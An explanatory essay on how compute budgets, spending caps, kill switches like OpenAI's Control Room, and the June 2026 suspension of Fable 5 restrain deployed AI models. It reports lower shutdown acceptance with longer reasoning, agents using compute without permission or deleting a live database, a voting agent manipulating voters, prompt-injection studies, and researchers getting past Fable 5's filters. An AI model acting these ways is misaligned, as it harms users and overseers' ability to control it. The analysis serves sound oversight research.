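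Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). They could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most kept the default. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, a related product, couldn't change the setting. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and called the earlier reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

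This is good evidence that a running-compute setting can affect users, because Anthropic changed the setting without replacing the models. The size of the effect is harder to determine because two other changes followed within six weeks. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write shorter messages, which lowered performance by 3% in one later evaluation. Neither change reduced the effort setting. The first complaints came before both changes, so the lower default is the most likely of the three to have caused those complaints, but Anthropic did not publish a measurement of its effect on users.

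One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip maker AMD, tried to measure how Claude Code's behaviour had changed. She found that it was reading fewer files before editing code and making more mistakes. But the decline she measured began in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning.

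Many users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting because it was short of compute. Anthropic denied this, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), but it had introduced stricter usage limits at peak hours. A usage limit can stop an agent halfway through a job without making its earlier steps worse, while a lower effort setting can reduce the quality of every step. A company that loses chips can choose between these measures, so the supplier who withdraws the chips doesn't decide which one users face.

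### More reasoning can make a model harder to manipulate

Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages or documents an agent reads. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested whether more reasoning helps a model resist such attacks. In one test, o1 models had to answer a question using a web page that also contained commands to write a particular word. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks worked less often, and in many of the study's tests the success rate approached zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these particular attacks.

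More reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. A request about wrongdoing can sometimes pass for a request for general information, and attackers found wordings that the model's policy did not clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply the law better with more time to think but still needs a law to apply. Developers have to write the rules, teach them to the model, and make it able to tell a user's instructions from text it is only meant to read.

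*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern in open models by varying their reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored hidden instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. The extra reasoning barely changed how often models refused harmful requests.

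Wu and colleagues also found that long reasoning is a danger if attackers can read it, because each extra token is another chance to reveal a secret or write something harmful. If that chance is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one such token is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. This matters most for open-weight models and services that display their reasoning. The final answer may still be harmless, since a model can repeat an attacker's instruction in its reasoning and then not follow it.

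Training also affects how much the extra reasoning helps. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that interpret images on pictures altered to mislead them. Additional inference compute helped the models that already had some resistance from training on similar attacks, but did little for the others.

### Longer reasoning can also make answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find out when extra reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant maths, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

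In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When it reasoned longer, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers had to look for such failures. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. Some of the steepest declines came from comparing a model's shorter and longer answers to the same question when no reasoning budget was set. A model may write more because it is already confused, so those declines don't prove that the length caused the errors. The experiments that set a reasoning budget are better evidence of a causal effect.

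Better training can make longer reasoning improve accuracy instead of reducing it. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio-understanding model whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, longer reasoning improved its accuracy up to a point. A version that also learned to avoid unnecessary reasoning did best, reaching 77.1% accuracy with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

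Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted this fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek's R1. These were answers to multiple-choice questions, not attempts to avoid a shutdown, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. But a rule limiting how long models could reason would have affected these three models differently.

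### What a budget leaves to training, instructions and permissions

Running compute most clearly affects how much work a system can attempt and how long or difficult a task it can finish. A larger compute budget also helps it succeed more reliably on many tasks, especially those where the model can check its work. Even then, the model's training determines how much it gains from the budget, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show.

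Whether a model agrees to help depends much more on how its developer trained it than on how much compute it runs on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques, but the models differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so two customers with the same token budget can get different answers.

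Routing can also affect safety, because it changes which model answers. ChatGPT's router had sent messages from people who seemed to be in distress to models designed for those conversations, and free users lost this feature when they lost the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default model did better on safety tests. Nobody could have told from the compute budget alone whether these users were better or worse off.

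An agent's resistance to manipulation depends on both compute and training. If a developer has trained an agent to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, more reasoning may help it do so in unfamiliar cases. A provider that cuts the agent's reasoning budget to limit what it can do may therefore also make the agent easier for an attacker to take over.

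## Can a budget or a shut-off restrain a deployed system?

A company that runs an agent can limit it without retraining the model. The simplest limit is a cap on tokens or money. When the agent's metered use reaches the cap, the provider refuses further requests until a new period begins or someone pays for more. For example, when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for the first week. After that they needed paid credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

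A metered permission limits how often an agent may use a particular tool. An agent that may issue 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each can't refund more than $1,000 a day. The provider can also revoke access by cancelling the key, a secret code that identifies the account. Every request made with that key then fails. Stopping a job ends one task and leaves the account's other tasks running.

### What a spending cap stops

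Suppose a company has an agent that maintains its customer database, and caps each job at $20. Tokens cost $2 per million, slightly less than GPT-6.2 Astra's cost on average in the Zero Energy hacking test, so the cap allows 10 million of them. One Friday evening, a network fault makes a software test fail. The agent reads the error, changes the code and runs the test again, using 50,000 tokens each time:

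cost of one attempt: 50,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.10

attempts before the cap: $20 ÷ $0.10 = 200

At one attempt a minute, the cap ends the loop after three hours and 20 minutes. Without the cap, the agent would still be trying on Monday morning, after running for 60 hours and spending $360.

The following week, the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes it. Reading the instructions and writing the command takes 10,000 tokens, which costs two cents, a thousandth of the cap. To prevent the deletion, the company would have had to set the cap below two cents, which would have been too low for even one attempt at the failing test.

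A budget limits how much work an agent can do but not which actions it can take, so it gives some protection against harms that take a lot of work. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on Zero Energy cost about $50, so a $20 cap would have ended the attack before it succeeded. To protect the database, the company needed to withhold permission to delete live data or require a person's approval. Limiting the number of deletions wouldn't have helped, because one was enough to do the damage.

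A cap also applies only to the compute that its owner meters. Agents have already used other computing systems without permission, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Letting affected people set the budget

The operator usually sets an agent's budget, even if the agent's mistakes would harm other people. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose letting the people an agent affects decide whether it runs and how much compute it gets.

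Their scheme works in periods. In each one, every verified member of the community has some governance currency, which is separate from compute, and can stake it on letting the agent run or on stopping it. The agent has none. The scheme calculates each side's strength by adding up the square roots of the stakes and squaring the result:

strength = (√x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + …)²

If five supporters stake 4 units each, their combined strength is (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who stakes 36 units has a strength of 36. The supporters win with only 20 units between them because the formula gives more weight to the number of people than to their wealth.

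The agent then runs only if it has passed an independent safety check, its support has reached a minimum, and the gap between the two sides is large enough. A running agent needs a smaller gap to continue than a new one needs to start, so that small swings of opinion don't keep switching it on and off. A larger gap also gives the agent more compute, up to a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

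The community's decision is a signed compute licence, a digital file that names the model, its compute budget and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature without a network connection and meters the compute the model uses. It stops running the model when the budget runs out or the licence expires, and the community then has to vote again.

The company that deploys the agent also posts a bond. If the agent causes harm, the company forfeits the bond to any victims who had staked against the agent. In return, the law would limit the company's liability to the bond as long as the agent stayed within its licence. This seems hard on victims who didn't expect the harm, since they would get nothing from the bond if they hadn't staked against the agent.

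The scheme depends on chips that can enforce licences, which exist only as prototypes, and on an honest holder of the key that signs the licences. It also needs a way to verify that voters are separate people who vote independently. If the opponent with 36 units kept 9 and gave 9 to each of three friends, their combined strength would be (4 × 3)² = 144, and they would defeat the supporters. An identity check wouldn't prevent this, because the friends are real people. Chandra and colleagues leave both collusion and fake identities to other systems.

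Chandra and colleagues recommend the scheme only for agents that affect a definable community, do reversible harm, have more impact with more compute, and produce results that someone can check. An agent that allocates electricity on a city's grid fits well, since people can tell whether the power stayed on. A general chatbot fits badly because it has no bounded community and some of its possible harms are catastrophic. They also exclude weapons because they consider a market inappropriate for them.

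Even for a suitable agent, the chip can confirm only facts such as which model ran and how much compute it used. In the database example, it would record a tiny amount of authorised computing. An auditor or something like a court would have to decide whether the agent had done harm.

Chandra and colleagues think the most important problem is that a capable agent might manipulate the people who vote on it, for example by behaving well until it had earned their trust. They offer some partial safeguards, such as basing compensation on verified outcomes rather than opinion, but no solution.

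Chandra and colleagues offer proofs but no trial or simulation. Their main theorem is that the scheme authorises an agent exactly when its broad support exceeds the opposition by the required margin. The proof assumes that participants know one another's preferences and that each side organises whenever doing so could change the result. Real votes often have low turnout, which Chandra and colleagues acknowledge would weaken these guarantees.

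### Compute limits as a punishment

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) proposes using compute limits to punish an AI system that breaks a rule. Computational law means writing legal rules as executable code. In the paper's main example, a contract for a robot guard dog becomes part of the dog's software. The dog must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night, must itself stay within 200 metres of it, and may use its taser. If the dog goes 250 metres away, the code reports a violation.

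Reporting a violation doesn't bring a machine back under control. Wiles argues that enforcement ultimately depends on controlling energy and information, both of which a prison restricts for people. For a machine, this means controlling its electricity, compute, data, network connections and motors. The system might lose some of its compute or electricity for a minor offence, and all of its power for a serious one. If the verdict turned out to be wrong, someone could switch the machine back on.

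This assumes that people control the power supply, as Wiles points out. It also assumes that taking away compute will make the machine or its owner behave better. A machine with less compute can do less, and an owner who pays for a partly disabled robot has a reason to fix it. But a robot guard dog that could process only half as many camera images might miss an intruder, and reducing an agent's reasoning can make it easier to manipulate.

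Wiles tested the dog's rules in five simple scenarios but didn't build or test any penalties. He also asked GPT-4 in January 2024 to translate four legal sentences into code. Three translations ran without an error message but contained the wrong rule. One was meant to keep satellites more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station but measured distance along the Earth's surface. A satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away, so an automatic penalty would have punished its operator for obeying the law. Wiles expects newer models to translate better, but he didn't notice the three mistakes until he was preparing the paper.

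### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has a working shut-off for its research jobs, called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026. When a researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment, Control Room gives the job an identity number. The job sends this number with each request for a model's output, and the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to withdraw that permission. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that output then ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh.

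OpenAI places the check where the model runs because research programs vary too much, and change too often, to rely on each one to stop itself. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the program that requested the output may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. A script that the agent had already started could therefore still finish.

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, not when the agent first does something wrong. Before that, OpenAI's staff may spend up to 30 minutes checking whether an alert is false. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 1,300 tokens a second. At that rate, an agent could use about 46,000 tokens in 35 seconds and 2.4 million in half an hour, while deleting the database took 10,000 tokens. A shut-off like this could interrupt an attack that takes hours, but it would usually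 be too late to stop a single destructive command.

CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI has separate tools that can take models that serve customers offline.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced a much larger shutdown in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

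On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

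On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, at first only on Anthropic's own platforms.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests to Fable 5 now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research.

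The order quickly cut off a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people, but it is less clear that the order reduced the danger. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing this, but if the finding is right, an attacker could have switched to another model. The clearest lasting change in Fable 5's behaviour came from the new filter. The suspension may have made Anthropic build the filter sooner, but how the filter worked did not depend on the amount of compute Fable 5 ran on.

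It is also unclear whether the government had the authority to issue the order. The Commerce Department often restricts exports of chips and chipmaking equipment through private letters, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) calls this order's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department advised that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress had not passed a law on remote access to support the order, and the later rule on rented chips lacked that support too. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

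Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent and fair process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI went along with this as a short-term step, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

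### Access to a model and access to chips

In the June order, the government used power over access, meaning the ability to refuse people the use of a particular model. The order took no chips from Anthropic, which could still use the same hardware to run the models the order didn't cover. A developer has power over access to its own service, as does a cloud company that offers the model to customers. A government has it if it can give these companies orders. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

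A company that supplies chips can reduce a developer's total compute, but the developer can choose what to cut. If SpaceX had taken back Colossus 1, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running on other suppliers' chips and used less compute for other work.

Controlling access can be much more precise, since a provider can block a single user, model or job. But it works only while the provider controls every copy of the model. The licence described in *Resourced Authority* would build access control into the chip, so that the chip wouldn't run a model without permission. Even then, someone with a stolen copy could run it on older chips that don't check licences.

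### Copies, resellers and falling prices

No provider can revoke access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In November, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, described using one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. The laptop's owner can add a spending cap or a stop button, but can also remove either one.

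A regulator may still have some influence over a large service that runs an open-weight model, but hardly any over a small, harmful job. Processing the 10,000 tokens from the database example with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10^14 operations (2 × 2.7 × 10^10 × 10^4). An H100 running at 30% of peak speed can do that in about two seconds. A laptop would take longer, but not long enough for anyone outside to notice.

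A provider that controls its model may still not know who uses it. When a reseller in China offers Claude, Anthropic sees the reseller's account rather than the customer. If it closes that account, the customer can go to another reseller. Multiple accounts also weaken spending caps, because a person with ten accounts capped at $20 each can spend $200. To enforce a single limit, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same person.

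A fixed spending cap also restrains a system less as models improve and inference gets cheaper. A $200 cap would have cut short GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months later, and its median run could have taken over the whole network under the same cap. To keep preventing such attacks, a company has to test each new model and lower its cap, which also leaves less money for legitimate work.

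### Services that people can't do without

Shutting down a system harms the people who rely on it, and the harm grows as they depend on it more. In June, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 included those that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their security work had become a reason to relax the order while most other users still waited. The suspension did less damage than it might have because customers could use Anthropic's other models.

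OpenAI built Control Room to refuse all requests if it fails. That is sensible for research, where a failure delays experiments. If an agent helped to dispatch ambulances, the same design could turn a software fault into an emergency. Letting the agent continue without permission would avoid that problem, but an attacker could then disable the shut-off by disabling the permission system.

Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause and a review with due process instead of an instant kill switch, partly because companies would be more willing to accept it. But a review takes time, and the agent may do more harm if it keeps running in the meantime. An operator can make a quick shut-off less disruptive by keeping an older model or trained staff ready to take over. The backup has to be good enough for the job, and the operator has to pay for it during the months or years when nobody needs it.
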